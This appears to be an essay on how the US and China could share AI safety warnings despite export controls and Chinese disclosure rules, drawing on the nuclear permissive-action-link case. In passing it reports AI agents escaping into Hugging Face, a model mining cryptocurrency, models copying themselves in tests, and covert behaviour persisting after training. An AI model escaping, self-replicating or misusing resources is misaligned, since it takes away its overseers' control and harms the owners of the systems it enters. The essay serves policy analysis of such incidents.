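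*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses a common model for the channel, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to open in 1987. Most of the centers' messages have been routine notices that arms-control treaties require, such as advance warning of missile tests. Regular use gives staff practice and makes an unusual message easier to recognise. An AI channel reserved for emergencies might go unused for a year, and then staff would be unsure how to interpret the first alert.

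### What stops a company from writing directly

American export controls cover technical information as well as goods. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, so companies need a licence to send Zhipu any technology covered by the department's export rules, even technology they could send to most other recipients without one. Two months later the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had co-hosted the scientists' dialogue on red lines. The rules don't cover published information, so OpenAI could put a test for deception on its website, where Zhipu could download it, but might need a licence to email Zhipu the test before publishing it.

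A one-line message such as "check whether your test machines are online" probably contains no export-controlled technology. But a lawyer would have to decide that, and few lawyers would want to be the first to approve such a message.

Chinese law creates similar doubts for Chinese developers. A company must not disclose state secrets, a category that officials interpret broadly, and needs a security review before sending "important data" abroad. More specific rules on software flaws, from 2021, require a company to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of a flaw in its own product. They also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker.

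In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in a vast number of computer systems. The engineer told the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as a security researcher anywhere would have been expected to do. China's industry ministry then suspended the division from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

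Even a lawful warning can hurt a developer politically. American developers have accused Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, and a board might ask why the company is helping the firms it accuses. In June 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to an article on Senator Jim Banks's website (*US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Bessent, who is negotiating the alert channel, said the day after the Shenzhen summit that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

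Banks also co-sponsors the antitrust bill, which treats China mainly as a threat that American developers should warn one another about. The bill would not lift export controls, so it would do little to help an OpenAI engineer warn a Chinese company about a flaw.

Chinese developers have their own reasons for suspicion. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in talks to fear of losing the AI race. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials recommend the talks because Washington would gain insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese company that admitted a weakness could reasonably expect American intelligence officers to read about it.

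Warnings from the other country are also hard to check. A Chinese developer cannot inspect an unreleased American model, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. American developers can check more easily when the warning concerns a Chinese open-weight model, because they can download it and test it themselves. A repeatable test avoids much of this difficulty, as it does between two American companies.

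### What Chinese developers publish, and who uses it

Chinese institutions publish more about dangerous AI behaviour than the state of the talks might suggest. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that an open-weight model from Meta had copied itself to run as a separate program in 50% of trials, and one from Alibaba had done so in 90%. The researchers had told the models to replicate, given them suitable tools and stored the model files on the same machine, so the copying was much easier than a real escape would be.

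In April 2025 AISI published tests that split replication into smaller steps, such as obtaining computing power and a model's weights. The best models managed many of the steps but struggled with others, including passing identity checks, and AISI did not yet consider them a credible threat. The Western testers reached a less alarming answer than the Fudan team did on the same question. Exchanging test designs could have settled the difference faster than two separate papers did.

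Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tested Chinese and American models in 2025 for seven kinds of risk, including hacking, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. None crossed its "red lines", but most were in its middle, cautionary zone for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed account of its R1 model in *Nature*, including safety tests that showed the model was vulnerable to jailbreaks when it ran without an outside filter.

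Companies disclose less consistently than institutes. Many Chinese model reports give scores for programming and mathematics but little information about dangerous abilities, so a missing result may mean the developer found nothing dangerous, did not test, or chose not to publish.

Western developers quickly adopted DeepSeek's methods for training models to reason. Examples of Western developers crediting a Chinese paper with changing their safety tests are much harder to find. Companies look for training methods because they improve products, but a safety finding has to reach someone already worried about the problem. Western governments mostly learn about Chinese models by testing them, as AISI and its American counterpart did with Kimi K3.

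Warnings from American developers do reach China. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS cites the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face as a reason for sustained talks. Tsinghua CISS knew of the escape because OpenAI and Hugging Face had announced it. The commentary also criticizes China for not setting out a clear public agenda for the dialogue and for letting the United States shape much of it.

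### The nuclear locks

People who favour sharing AI safety knowledge with China often cite an American decision of the early 1960s. In late 1960, members of Congress visiting European bases saw American nuclear bombs on the aircraft of NATO allies, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent their use. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, were developing a coded lock inside the weapon that kept it from arming until someone entered the right numbers. These locks became known as permissive action links. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in NATO countries.

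Locks on American weapons could not stop a Soviet officer from firing a Soviet one, so some American officials wanted Moscow to copy the idea. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at a public arms-control symposium in Michigan. He explained their purpose and roughly how they worked, but did not share circuit diagrams or reveal how to defeat a lock.

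The two-developer model helps explain why this was possible. The saving to the sender, s, was enormous, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. The cost, c, was small, because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful, and the early locks were simple enough that a capable engineer could design one from the general idea. The Soviet Union did not have to trust the Americans, since it could design and test its own locks. One government owned the technology, so no company risked losing a customer.

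The American disclosure also carried a risk, because locks could have made Soviet commanders more willing to spread their weapons among forward units. That would have made the arsenal both safer and easier to use. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but it had other strong reasons to keep control over its generals, so it is unclear how much the disclosure contributed.

The case supports a narrower conclusion than its admirers sometimes draw, because Washington described a remedy that worked without admitting its failures. In January 1961 a bomber had broken up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which came close to exploding. The crash was public, but the government kept secret for decades how close the bomb had come. The two countries did not agree until 1971 to notify each other at once of an accidental or unauthorised incident that risked a nuclear detonation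 and war. The planned AI channel resembles that agreement more than it resembles McNaughton's speech.

AI developers also have no equivalent of the lock to give away. OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced covert behaviour in models by training against it but could not eliminate it. Many AI remedies make a model more useful as well as safer, so a developer that shares one gives up more than it would by sharing a lock. Companies hold the knowledge, so a president cannot decide to describe it in a speech. The lock stayed inside the weapon, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

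### What could be exchanged, and through whom

A warning between rival countries has one more cost than a warning between companies. Let g be the commercial or military advantage that it gives the other side, as the sender's government sees it. The sender then gains only if

s > c + g.

If preventing an accident abroad is worth 6 to a developer and writing the warning takes effort worth 2, sharing is worthwhile only when g, the developer's loss from helping a competitor, is below 4. For findings about mistakes in test environments, g is close to zero. For a training method that makes agents both obedient and capable, g may be too large for any safety benefit to justify sharing it.

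| Finding | Advantage given away | Most suitable route |
|---|---|---|
| Test machines are online by mistake | Almost none | Public notice |
| A flaw in software that both sides use | Little, once the maker has repaired it | The software's maker |
| A repeatable test for deception | Little | Published paper, with the test attached |
| An agent is loose in the other country's systems | Some embarrassment | The victim directly, and the government channel |
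| A jailbreak that yields weapons instructions | Potentially large | Governments, describing only the type of attack |
| A training method that improves control and performance | Large | Probably none |

Information about software flaws is the easiest kind to exchange privately. Chinese rules let a company report an unpublished flaw to the foreign maker of the product, and American controls on hacking tools do not cover vulnerability disclosure. If Moonshot's agents had found the flaw in JFrog's software store before OpenAI's did, Moonshot could have told JFrog, which would have repaired it for OpenAI and everyone else without Moonshot and OpenAI having to speak. But, as with OpenAI's own message to JFrog, no one would have learned from the repair how the agents had been behaving.

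Publication is the obvious way to warn others about behaviour like that, and it avoids most of the export-control problem. Authors could make the warnings more useful by putting incidents in a short separate notice, in Chinese and English, with the test and the log pattern to search for. If Alibaba's researchers had done this with ROME, a security team could have used the notice without reading the paper.

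*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the official talks stay a modest exchange of technical practice and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. It also recommends that each side send technical experts along with senior officials, because the Geneva talks stalled in 2024 partly for lack of that mix. But trade negotiators now coordinate the talks on AI, and Fudan CGAIG, a research centre in Shanghai, expects this to pull them towards export controls.

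IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a fuller arrangement, in which the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notification and review incidents together afterwards. Its working groups would include people from industry, who matter most for learning from incidents because officials who relay a warning between ministries can lose a detail that an engineer needs. Joint review would also let each side correct its first account, as Anthropic did a month after its first disclosure.

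A third country could carry reports that neither side wants to send directly. Singapore has good relations with both and has proposed a pilot for exchanging incident reports. It seems better placed than the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries but no major Western democracy (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Washington would probably accept only a loose arrangement. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

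Each country could begin by submitting an incident that is already public, such as ROME's cryptocurrency mining or the Hugging Face breach. The other side's engineers would then list what they still needed to know to check their own systems. Neither side would give up a secret by asking, and both would learn from the questions what a useful alert has to contain.
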